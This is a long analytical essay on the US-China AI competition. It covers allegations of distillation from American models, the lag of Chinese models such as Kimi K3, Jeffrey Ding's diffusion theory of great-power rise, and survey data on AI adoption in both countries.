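Lambert suggests that Chinese companies also get by with less because catching up takes less compute than going first. Once OpenAI had shown that training a model to reason at length works, no competitor had to spend compute finding that out. A company saves this compute only while it has someone ahead to follow, so the saving can keep a lag short but can't by itself turn it into a lead.

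### How distillation works

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs or judgements, is a more direct way of learning from the leader. A developer that wants its model to get better at fixing bugs might send 100,000 broken programs to the stronger model, test the repairs and discard those that fail. It would then train its own model to reproduce the successful repairs, along with any reasoning the stronger model displayed. The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's attempts so that training can reward the better ones.

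Developers routinely distill their own models to make small, cheap versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build rival models, and neither sells access in China.

In February 2026 OpenAI told the US House of Representatives' committee on China that people at DeepSeek had used disguised connections to collect outputs from its models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, including more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

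Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. If its numbers are right and each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected about 7 billion tokens. It had pre-trained K2 on 15.5 trillion, more than 2,000 times as many. Claude's answers would then be too few to have supplied much of the model's general knowledge, but they could have mattered in post-training, where a fairly small number of good examples can teach a new skill.

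DeepSeek had already denied a version of the charge. It told reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, which would have included some AI-written text. The denial covers only R1 and doesn't address Anthropic's later accusations.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from Fable?

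Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the export controls cover. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's test results support the distillation charge. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of hacking. K3 was much weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

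That score has other possible explanations. K3 also did badly on FrontierMath, though Anthropic doesn't block mathematics. A month after K3, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored over 50% on ExploitBench, so a Chinese developer can evidently acquire the skill despite Claude's safeguards.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, less than six weeks before Moonshot launched K3. Pre-training a 2.8-trillion-parameter model takes much longer than that, so any answers from the public version of Fable could have affected only the last stage of K3's training.

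Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little to K3. In Interconnects, he credits Moonshot's skill at the engineering problems American companies also face. He doesn't measure distillation's contribution, but the dates and the token arithmetic both support his view. Distillation probably saves Chinese companies some work in post-training, especially on skills such as programming, where they can collect plenty of examples. It is unlikely to be the main reason the lag is six months rather than two years.

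American companies have made distillation harder. In February Anthropic said it had built programs to detect suspicious patterns of requests, tightened checks on the kinds of account most often abused, and begun sharing warning signs with other AI companies and cloud providers. Leading developers also tend to show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, which would be more useful for training. By late November The Business Times was describing a distillation crackdown, along with the chip curbs, as a threat to Chinese model development. But no developer that sells to the public can block distillation completely, because a request meant for distillation may look just like any other customer's.

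### Models that nobody outside has seen

The surest way to prevent distillation is not to release a model, and American companies have sometimes delayed release for weeks or longer. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, before the company announced it on 7 April. The public could not use a model of that class until June, when Fable 5 came out.

K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index depends heavily on the starting date, assuming Mythos Preview would have scored at least as high as K3.

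| Date from which the lag is counted | K3's lag at launch |
|---|---|
| Public release of the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview in April | 3.3 months |
| Use of Mythos Preview inside Anthropic by the end of February | At least 4.5 months |

The last row is unfair to Moonshot, because it compares an internal date for the American model with a public date for the Chinese one. Moonshot's staff must have had K3 before July too. A fair comparison subtracts that delay:

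internal lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

If Moonshot had a finished K3 six weeks before launch, its lag behind Mythos Preview by internal dates would be a little over three months, about the same as by public dates. There is no good public evidence on how long Chinese companies hold models before release, but they do have unreleased ones. MiniMax was already developing M4.1 when it launched M4, and Alibaba announced its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 before releasing the weights.

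In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted the strongest could be released safely. If a company withholds such a model for six months while its Chinese competitors release theirs promptly, a public lag of six months means an internal lag of a year. Published estimates would then understate the American lead. They could even show China catching up while it was falling further behind, if American companies kept improving their internal models but stopped releasing better ones.

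### Will the gap widen?

Some of the most pessimistic forecasts have come from Chinese developers. At the January conference in Beijing, Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, despite the excitement over Chinese open models. Lin gave Chinese companies no more than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years, and called even that optimistic. Both men had reasons to complain about a shortage of chips, but no obvious reason to talk down their own companies' prospects.

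Both men were speaking six months before K3 launched. Afterward, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that people should take more seriously the possibility of China leading outright, because it trains models more efficiently. He still expected American companies to stay ahead because they can raise more money. Epoch AI's revenue figures support that expectation. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

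Forecasts based on chips alone have a poor record. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts put the American lead at three years or more around the time of the first export controls. By Epoch AI's count of company-owned chips, China's share of the world's AI compute had fallen by the end of 2025, but Chinese models did not fall further behind. Anyone who predicts that scarce compute will lengthen the lag has to explain why the shortage will hurt more in future than it has so far.

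The lag may grow because Huawei is using up its stock of foreign memory, American companies are adding chips faster than China can, and the November rule targets the rented chips that had made up for some of the shortage. A lag somewhat longer than six or seven months therefore seems more likely in 2027 than a Chinese lead. Much depends on how strictly Washington enforces the rule and whether Beijing lets in more H200s. Chip sellers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain the new licences, so any effect on Chinese models probably won't appear until later that year.

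## The argument that diffusion matters more than being first

The importance of a six- or nine-month lag depends on what a country gains by having a technology first. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the gain is smaller than most people assume, because power comes mainly from using a technology widely. He told a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he began studying the industrial revolutions for lessons about AI competition, and found that every case went against the usual emphasis on innovation.

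Ding (2021) set out the theory in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*. He developed it in journal articles and then in a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book won a prize for the year's best book in international relations, according to *Research*, Ding's online list of publications.

### From a new technology to national power

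The chain of causes in Ding's theory begins with a general-purpose technology. He counts a technology as general-purpose if it is widely used, keeps improving, and requires further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electric vehicles don't qualify, because people use them only for transport. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast interview, Ding points out that advances in AI are changing electric vehicles, but not the reverse. He also thinks no country can monopolise innovation in a field as broad as electricity or AI. If he is right, all the great powers will have access to roughly the same technology, and the differences between them will come from how they use it.

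To use a new technology, firms need people who can fit it to their own work. Ding concludes that "ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors" matter most. He calls the institutions that supply these engineers "skill infrastructure". In Britain during the first industrial revolution they included mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures, and in late twentieth-century America they included computer science degrees. These institutions turn what a few experts know into standard methods that an average graduate can learn. That is why mechanical engineering developed after mechanisation, electrical engineering after electrification and computer science after the computer. Trained engineers also carry information between the firms that make a technology and the firms that use it.

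Adoption is still slow, because firms in each industry have to reorganise, as factory owners did for electric motors. Ding estimates that past technologies of this kind often took four or five decades to have their full effect.

He cares about the effect on productivity, the amount an economy produces from its workers and equipment. Small differences in productivity growth add up over such long periods. If two countries start level and productivity grows by 2% a year in one and 1% in the other, the faster country is only 5% ahead after five years but 48% ahead after 40.

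In an interview with Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, Ding called economic power the most "fungible" kind, because a country can convert it into military strength and gains prestige from economic success. He defines a great power as a country whose economy is both large and efficient, which rules out Switzerland because it is too small and populous countries with low productivity.

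Ding's historical research concentrates on the middle of this chain, from skills to adoption to productivity. He says much less about how a rich country becomes a dominant one. The political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise this in a review roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). They note that countries can be among the best at spreading technology without dominating world politics, and ask whether diffusion is necessary but not sufficient for dominance.

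### Leading-sector theory

Ding mainly argues against leading-sector theory, the view that states rise by dominating innovation in the newest, fastest-growing industries. The historian Paul Kennedy helped popularise it in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, according to a 2024 review in the IMF's magazine. The political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson developed a detailed version in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), which links the rise of world powers to bursts of innovation in industries such as cotton, railways, steel and electronics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises the approach by quoting the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers had historically become dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

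The theory that being first matters most is a reasonable one. A country that makes a breakthrough can for a time sell something nobody else can make, at well above cost. The profits pay for more research and attract skilled people and specialised suppliers, which makes the lead harder to close. They can also pay for a navy. By the time foreigners learn to copy the product, the leader may have moved on to the next one. If it hasn't, it declines, so the theory explains why powers fall as well as why they rise.

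Both theories centre on technology, and sometimes on the same technologies. Ding's thesis treats iron and steam power as both possible leading sectors and possible general-purpose technologies, so showing that iron mattered to Britain doesn't favour either theory. Ding compares the two theories by how the gains from technology arrived.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while the new industry is growing fastest | Decades later, after many industries have adapted |
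| Where the advantage lies | In inventing first and keeping others out | In adopting more widely than others |
| How many sectors benefit | A few new industries, with some spillover | Most of the economy |
| Whose skills matter most | Top scientists and inventors | A large number of average engineers |

A small productivity gain across many sectors can raise national output more than a large gain in one. If an industry that makes up 5% of the economy doubles its productivity, and nothing else changes, output rises by 5%. A technology that raises productivity by only 15% across 60% of the economy adds 9%. A leading-sector theorist would answer that a successful new industry doesn't stay at 5%, since it can grow by exporting. Cotton goods, for example, made up about half of Britain's exports by 1830.

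### Britain in the first industrial revolution

Cotton is the obvious leading sector of the first industrial revolution. British inventors mechanised spinning in the late eighteenth century, and the industry grew extremely fast. If leading-sector theory is right, Britain should have used the profits from cotton to pull ahead of the Netherlands and France quickly, and other British industries should have benefited mainly through their links with cotton.

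Ding argues that Britain's advantage came later and from a wider range of industries, because iron machinery, and mechanised work generally, spread gradually through the whole economy. In his thesis he describes a delayed surge in British industrialisation, where leading-sector theory would expect a fast rise.

He also argues that Britain had a higher average level of technical knowledge among its machinists and early mechanical engineers, who installed machines, repaired them and adapted them to new trades. He sees no clear British advantage in great inventors, since France was also producing many of the major breakthroughs. According to Drezner's summary of the book, British trade associations supported these engineers and put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

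The spread of machinery is hard to separate from the cotton industry, which is the weak point in this case. Mill owners were major customers for machines. A mechanic who learned to build spinning frames could later build machines for other trades, and cotton profits paid for much of that learning. Ding may be right that most of the gain came from outside cotton, but the gain might have come later, or to a different country, if mechanics had not trained in the cotton industry. On that reading, dominance in a leading sector was one way Britain built its skill infrastructure.

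### American machine tools and German chemistry

Between 1870 and the First World War, the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power, in efficiency as well as size. Leading-sector theorists have tended to pay more attention to Germany, which dominated the new chemical industry and had the best research universities. The United States was so far behind in chemistry that its best students went to Germany for doctorates. If leadership in a new science-based industry were decisive, Germany should have replaced Britain as the leading economic power.

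Ding credits American success to interchangeable manufacturing. Craftsmen had traditionally filed each metal part by hand to fit one particular gun or lock. With accurate machine tools, a factory could cut thousands of parts so alike that any one would fit any copy of the product. Less skilled workers could then assemble the product, and owners could repair it with spare parts. Manufacturers of sewing machines, bicycles and many other products adopted the method, often using similar tools.

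The method needed large numbers of mechanical engineers, and Ding thinks American colleges were better at producing them. The federal government had given the states land to fund colleges that taught practical subjects, and many of these land-grant colleges built strong engineering departments. Ordinary colleges across the country could therefore train engineers, and their courses were closely tied to industrial practice. According to Wei and Solingen, Ding argues that even in chemicals, where German scientists were the better inventors, the American advantage was in applying basic chemical processes across many industries.

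Germany had a commanding lead in one of the most advanced industries of the age but did not become the most productive economy, which is good evidence against a strict version of leading-sector theory. However, Ding's own summary of the period refers to "America and Germany's overtaking of Britain", so the theory was roughly right that Germany would rise, though wrong about which country would gain most.

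The case is weaker as evidence that engineering education made the difference. American manufacturers also had a huge home market without internal tariffs, plenty of coal, oil and iron ore, and millions of immigrants to employ. Making identical products in bulk is more profitable in a large market, so interchangeable manufacturing would probably have spread faster in the United States than in Germany even if both countries had trained engineers equally well.

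### Japan's lead in electronics

In the 1980s Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power. Henry Kissinger warned that Japan's economic strength would turn into military power. In a poll from the end of the decade, more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union. Ding's thesis shows that leading sectors grew faster in Japan than in the United States from 1960 to 1990, so the Americans' worry was justified according to leading-sector theory.

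Japan's productivity rose from about 30% of the American level to a peak that Ding has variously put at about 90% and about 95%. The country stopped catching up in the 1990s, which Ding blames on slow computerisation. Japanese companies made excellent electronic goods, but firms in other sectors, especially services, were slower than American ones to reorganise their work around computers.

His best evidence is a comparison between the industries that made information technology and those that used it heavily. Japanese productivity grew as fast as American productivity in the first group but far more slowly in the second, according to China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. If Japan had simply become worse at innovation, its electronics makers should have fallen behind too.

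Ding traces the difference to the supply of software engineers. Japan's education ministry tried to control the software curriculum centrally and concentrated on a few elite university departments. American universities set their own courses, and many more of them taught computing than in Japan. The United States also admitted large numbers of foreign students and engineers, while Japan was fairly closed to them.

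Wei and Solingen consider Japan an especially valuable case because the expected power transition did not happen. Successful countries tend to be good at both inventing and adopting technology, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Japan led in major new industries but spread computers less widely, and it did not overtake the United States.

But Japan's share and property prices also collapsed at the start of the 1990s, leaving its banks with bad loans for years. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to the stall. Comparing industries only partly rules out these other causes, because electronics makers could sell abroad while shops, banks and other services depended on weak demand at home. A shop that keeps its staff through a slump sells less per worker, so its measured productivity falls however many computers it has.

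David Kang, an international relations scholar, objects more basically that he thinks Japan was never likely to catch up because its population was too small. He estimates that Japan had about a third as many people as the United States, so it would have needed to produce three times as much per person to match the American economy. Ding replies that Japan had about half as many people as the United States, and that the challenge was real, since Japanese output per person reached about 85% of the American level and total output reached 71%.

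Ding is right about the population, but his two output figures can't come from the same method. A country with half as many people and 85% of the output per person has about 43% of the total output, not 71%. The 71% probably reflects the very strong yen of the mid-1990s, which inflated the dollar value of Japan's output. Measured by what Japan could make, its economy was less than half the size of the American one, so Kang has a good point about total size. But size doesn't explain why Japan's productivity stopped catching up, which is what Ding studied.

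Kang also attributes Japan's slow growth, just under 1% a year from 1990 to 2019, to a complacent political culture that was unwilling to reform. This may be an alternative to Ding's explanation or part of it, since a ministry that won't loosen its control of university courses is also failing to reform.

### The Soviet Union and the cross-country test

In a 2023 article, Ding added the Soviet Union as an example of a country that was much better at inventing than at spreading its inventions. It did very well on the usual measures of scientific strength, such as research spending and the number of people with doctorates, and it launched the first satellite. But it never computerised its economy on a large scale, and its productivity stagnated. Ding cites a 1969 CIA report that concluded the country lacked the quick, almost biological processes by which new methods spread elsewhere.

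The Soviet case shows that a country can be strong in research and still fail economically. It is less useful for testing Ding's views on skills, because the Soviet Union trained engineers in enormous numbers but lacked competing firms with a reason to adopt better methods. The case fits his broader view of diffusion, since he says that organic, market-based forces have to drive adoption among smaller businesses. It also suggests that skill infrastructure does little good without those forces.

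Great powers are too few for a statistical test, so in his book Ding also looks at a larger group of countries during the spread of computers. He measures skill infrastructure by the training of software engineers and adoption by computerisation. If the theory is right, countries that do better on the first should also do better on the second. Wei and Solingen describe this as a check on whether the theory applies beyond the great powers, and Drezner counts the book's quantitative evidence in its favour. Ding's 2021 thesis had no such chapter, so he seems to have added the test after developing the theory from the historical cases.

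A positive result supports only one step in the argument, that skills lead to adoption. It can't show that computerisation raised productivity enough to change which country was strongest. It's also uncertain whether the skills caused the adoption. Students are more likely to study software engineering in a country where employers already use computers, and rich countries can more easily afford both computers and universities. Researchers can adjust for income, but it's much harder to adjust for everything else that might make a country good at both training engineers and adopting computers. The test also covers only one technology, and software engineers may have mattered more for computers than mechanics did for steam.

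### Whether the winners also led in invention

Ding's argument would be strongest if the countries that rose had been mediocre inventors, but the evidence partly contradicts that. In July 2026, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues published *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, a history of innovation built from English Wikipedia. They used language models to find articles about technological innovations and record when and where each innovation first worked. The resulting list has 54,079 entries and ends in 1999.

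By their count, Britain produced many innovations per person during and after the first industrial revolution. The United States rose steadily through the nineteenth century and was the world's largest single source of innovations by the early twentieth. So the winners in Ding's first two cases were also leading inventors, or becoming so. In the third case, the United States was well ahead at the start. The economists' examples for the computer age are the transistor, the integrated circuit, the microprocessor, the mobile phone and the personal computer, all of which they place in the United States.

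Japan led in making and selling certain electronic products, but Americans had invented the general-purpose technology itself and still dominated microprocessors and software. A leading-sector theorist could therefore say that computing was the true leading sector of the period and that the country that led in it won. Ding's thesis discusses a version of this argument, known as "Wintelism" after Microsoft's Windows and the chipmaker Intel.

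The Wikipedia data are biased towards inventions that many people went on to use, because those are more likely to have an article. This probably makes inventors in successful countries look better, and it means the count partly measures diffusion. The economists compared their figures with patents and found no systematic bias towards English-speaking countries, but the comparison covers only the late twentieth century, not the period when Britain was competing with France.

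Other results from Buera and colleagues favour Ding. Over the past three centuries, one or two countries at a time have produced half of the world's innovations, with less than a tenth of its people and a minority of its output. Australia, Canada and Belgium became prosperous with few innovations of their own. Japan after the war and China more recently grew rapidly in the same way. They also built a statistical model of 63 countries from 1500 to 1999, in which barriers to adopting foreign ideas explain nearly nine-tenths of the variation in output per person by 1900.

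That result is about why some countries were rich and others poor, and it doesn't show that adoption also decides which of several rich countries comes first. By 1900, France, Germany, Britain and the United States could all get one another's inventions fairly easily, so barriers to adoption would separate them much less than they separated Britain from India.

In the model, the rise of Britain and the United States comes mainly from the productivity of their own researchers. The economists tested this explanation against the possibility that British and American researchers had unusually good access to foreign ideas. They did not test it against the use of technology by ordinary firms, so the result does not by itself vindicate leading-sector theory. They also find that a country tends to grow faster after a decade in which it has produced more innovations, and that other countries grow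 faster when the world's leading innovator produces more. Inventing therefore seems to bring some benefit that other countries don't fully share.

Ding's evidence shows that invention alone isn't enough to make a country the leading power. It doesn't show that invention is unimportant, and he doesn't really claim that. When the host of the EIG podcast summarised his theory as requiring a country to be both close to the "bleeding edge" and able to spread the technology, Ding didn't object. He has no historical example of a country that became the leading power while far behind the technological frontier. A country only a few months behind is in a very different position, and nothing in his three cases suggests that so short a lag mattered.

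### Three cases and a choice of technology

Ding studies only three cases, but by the usual count there have been only three industrial revolutions, so he has not picked convenient ones. Still, any two great powers differ in dozens of ways, and three outcomes can't separate that many possible causes. Ding learns more by examining when productivity rose in each case and in which industries. This evidence counts against leading-sector theory more than it supports the particular importance of engineering education, because a large market, easy credit or weak guilds could also have helped a technology spread and produced the same late gains across many industries.

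Wei and Solingen would also like Ding to say in advance which institutions make good skill infrastructure, instead of inferring it from the countries where diffusion succeeded. Otherwise the theory could become circular, with any successful country credited with good institutions. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify their exact form. He answers that the form has changed over time, from night lectures to university degrees, but the function of widening and standardising engineering knowledge has stayed the same. He suggests that decentralised systems may be better at this because universities can respond to new demands without waiting for a ministry, which other researchers could at least test on new cases.

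The choice of technology raises the same worry. Ding credits interchangeable manufacturing, rather than electricity, for the United States overtaking Britain before 1914, because electricity spread through American factories too late. In the British case, he gives more weight to iron machinery than to the steam engine, which is the usual choice. Both decisions are defensible and fit his view that these technologies take decades to pay off. But an observer in 1890 who accepted his theory would probably have watched the spread of electricity and missed that interchangeable manufacturing was changing the balance of power.

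Drezner is persuaded by Ding that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, even though a sentence of Drezner's own serves as a summary of the older view. His main complaint is that he thinks the theory is of little use for looking ahead unless people can recognise a general-purpose technology before it has spread. Ding replies that researchers are getting better at this. One method counts how many fields of technology appear among the patents that use a technology's vocabulary. Patents that cite work on machine learning come from a much wider range of fields than those that cite biotechnology, which is one of Ding's reasons for thinking that AI is a general-purpose technology. Such counts show where people are trying to use a technology, but not how much it will raise productivity or in which country.

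Victor Seow, a historian of technology, asks who decides what counts as successful adoption. Officials may report that a system is in place when few people use it, or when it works badly and nobody maintains it. His question matters when comparing countries, because the easiest things to count, such as purchases and user accounts, are weak evidence of whether firms have changed how they work.

Drezner also objects that the book has almost no politics in it. New technology creates losers, who may resist it, and Ding says little about how governments deal with them. The long delays add to the problem, because few politicians will have a reason to act in time if a change in the balance of power begins decades before anyone can see it. Ding agrees that diffusion is hard to promote, because its benefits are spread thinly over many people while a favoured industry can lobby for itself. But he doesn't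 accept that this counts against the theory. He says his job was to find out how technology affects the rise and fall of great powers, and that putting the answer into practice is up to policymakers.

He advises the United States to train more engineers, keep admitting Chinese students, and worry less about advanced technology leaking to China. This advice depends on his judgement, made before the Chinese models of 2025 and 2026 appeared, that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy.

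## How widely AI is used in China and the United States

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argued that debates about China's rise give too much weight to what it invents. He thinks China is much better at inventing technology than at using it, so he expects the United States to spread AI more successfully than China.

People usually judge a country's technological strength by its patents, scientific papers, research spending and top universities. Ding treats these as measures of innovation capacity, and separately measures diffusion capacity by how widely firms and people use existing technology. In an interview reproduced in the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he says the important thing is whether breakthroughs reach small businesses in places like Qinghai, an inland Chinese province, or Iowa, where he grew up.

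China's rank depends heavily on which capacity is measured. It does very well on counts of patents and papers. But Ding reports in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China came 83rd and the United States 16th when the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, ranked countries by people's access to and use of digital technology. A rank can make a modest difference look large, and a national average hides the contrast between Shanghai and a poor rural county. Even so, 83rd is too low for a country that leads the world in using technology.

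### Cloud computing and the supply of skills

Ding's best evidence about firms is their use of cloud computing, which means renting storage and software over the internet. A firm that already does this can add AI by paying for one more service, while a firm that keeps paper records has to digitise them first. In 2018 over 85% of American firms used the cloud, more than double the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that less than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized businesses had begun using data to make predictions, for example to manage their supplies. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), also by Ding, adds that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and factory software, and compares China to the Soviet Union of the 1960s.

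Ding accepts that China has spread some technologies very quickly, including mobile payments and high-speed rail, but he regards them as exceptions. Anyone with a phone can start using a chatbot, as with mobile payments, so a rapid rise in Chinese chatbot use would not refute him. Rapid adoption by ordinary firms would be much harder for him to explain.

He also blames regulation. Rules on data storage and internet censorship make foreign cloud services hard for small Chinese firms to use, and large state-owned companies have hesitated to put their data in anyone's cloud. In April 2023 Beijing proposed requiring developers to verify that their training data were true, which is nearly impossible for data drawn from much of the internet. It later relaxed some of the rules. A large market has developed despite them. By early 2026 the internet regulator had registered more than 1,177 generative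 AI services, according to Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard University.

Open-weight models may also have weakened the cloud argument. A state-owned bank that won't send its data to an outside company can run DeepSeek or Qwen on its own machines, if it can get the chips. Small firms rarely have the machines or staff for this, so the cloud gap probably still matters for them.

Ding reports that China has less than half as many people able to apply AI as the United States, although it produces more science and engineering graduates. China's labour ministry put the shortage of such people at 5 million. In 2018 the education ministry approved a degree in AI, and universities across the country soon offered it, but many lacked the computers and data to give students practical experience. From 2015 to 2019, university and company researchers in the United States co-wrote more than twice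 as many AI papers as those in China, which Ding takes as a sign that knowledge moves more easily between universities and companies in the United States.

The evidence on skills favours the United States, but it is getting old. Students who began the new Chinese degree in 2019 would normally have graduated in 2023, so workforce counts made before then missed them. AI may also reduce the number of specialists a firm needs, because current models can write much of the software that connects them to the firm's records. This would be more helpful to the country with the larger shortage.

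### Whether Ding has changed his mind

Nearly all of Ding's figures cover the years before ChatGPT, but he has not withdrawn the claim, even after the rise of DeepSeek. In April 2025 he told a student interviewer that China still had a diffusion deficit and that many of its companies still did not use the cloud (Wang, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*). He considered the United States "very well positioned" but thought it too early to say how well China would adopt AI. In December 2025, on Good Authority's podcast *Who will win the AI race?*, he was still arguing that diffusion decides technological leadership.

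He is more pessimistic about American policy, and told the South China Morning Post in January 2026 that the Trump administration had done much more to damage than to improve the United States' ability to spread AI over the coming decades. So the United States may not have the advantage he expects, even if he is right about China's weakness.

The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deployment, pointing to its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), recorded in October, the economist Martin Chorzempa discussed why China's lead in adoption may be smaller than many people assume. Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of adoption. A person may have access to AI without using it, use it occasionally without relying on it, or rely on it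 without producing more.

### American firms and workers

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI use by businesses. Every two weeks it surveys about 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). A business counts as a user if it used AI in any of its functions in the previous two weeks. By that definition, the share of American employers using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

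The Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out a firm that used a chatbot to write its advertisements. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that the share on that narrower definition rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. It then jumped to 17 or 18%, mostly because the new wording was broader. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The share slipped from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

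Large firms use AI more than small ones. Averaged over six surveys to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21 to 24% of those with fewer than 50. The increase in early 2026 was uneven, with use rising among firms with at least 20 employees between December and May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Use can also vary a lot within a sector. Health and social care businesses overall used AI only slightly more than the national average, but nursing homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices.

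Other American surveys give much higher figures.

| Source | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms, each counted once | Late October 2026 | 25% |
| Census Bureau | Firms, weighted by employees | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers using generative AI for their jobs | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| Ramp | Firms in its payment data that paid for AI that month | Sept 2026 | 56% |
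| Atlanta Fed | Firms, weighted by employees | Late 2025 | 78% |

Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, attributes the gap between the Census and Atlanta Fed figures to weighting. The Census Bureau counts a small landscaping company and a giant bank as one firm each, while the Atlanta Fed gives the bank more weight because it has more staff. Weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census answers by employment, which raises the share from 18% to 32%, still far below the Atlanta Fed's 78%. The rest must come from differences such as which firms answer, who answers for them and how the question is worded. Ramp's sample is biased because it includes only businesses that use the company's payment services. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, warns against treating such figures as a ranking or a trend.

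Ding's theory is about whether technology reaches ordinary firms, so the unweighted Census figure is the most relevant to it. By that measure, three-quarters of American employers do not yet use AI in a typical fortnight. The share using it has risen fairly quickly, by more than 7 points in under a year, and firms have predicted the rise well. Over 20% expected to be using AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), and by the end of June 21.7% were.

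*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of American firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Between 50 and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance had adopted it, so American use is concentrated in office work.

### How many people use AI in China

About 602 million people in China used a generative AI product in the six months to December 2025. They made up 42.8% of the population, up from under 18% a year earlier. These are official figures from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), as reported by China Innovation Watch, a business newsletter. Good figures for Chinese firms are much harder to find.

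The newsletter compares this with a survey by the St. Louis Federal Reserve, which found that 54.6% of working-age American adults used generative AI, and concludes that China is behind. But the Chinese percentage is a share of the whole population, including infants and people in their nineties. Somewhat more than two-thirds of China's population is aged 15 to 64. If nine-tenths of the users were in that age group, which is a guess, about 56% of working-age people would have used AI, slightly more than in the United States. The Chinese figure also counts anyone who tried a chatbot once in six months. The two figures are too close, and defined too differently, to show which country is ahead. China has far more users in total because it has four times as many people.

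Microsoft (2026) uses one method to estimate the share of people in each country who used a generative AI product during a given period, which should make the figures easier to compare. It starts with anonymous data from its own software and adjusts for the use of other devices, internet access and population. Its estimates for the first quarter of 2026 were 31.3% for the United States and 16.4% for China, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). The US figure rose to 33.0% in the second quarter, placing the country 21st in the world, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

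Microsoft's estimates are low in both countries, but more so in China, so they don't show that Americans are twice as likely to use AI. The American survey figure is about 1.7 times Microsoft's, while China's official figure is 2.6 times Microsoft's even without adjusting for age. Microsoft mainly observes Windows computers and its own services, such as the Bing search engine and the Copilot assistant, but many Chinese people use AI on their phones, through Chinese apps that Microsoft can't observe. The Star notes that Microsoft lacked consolidated data for China. An earlier edition of Microsoft's estimates put China at 15.4% and the United States at 26.3%, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). China's figure has since risen by only 1 point, which is hard to reconcile with an official count that more than doubled in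 2025.

Regular use is a better measure than a single try, and the evidence for regular use in China is weaker. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) found in a survey that chatbot use in China was broad but shallow, although heavy users suggested that deeper use might soon follow. The Wire China reports that the top Chinese models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones. This is a weak guide to use within each country, because people worldwide use ChatGPT. It also misses some users of Chinese models, since companies can download Qwen or DeepSeek and build it into their own products without telling anyone.

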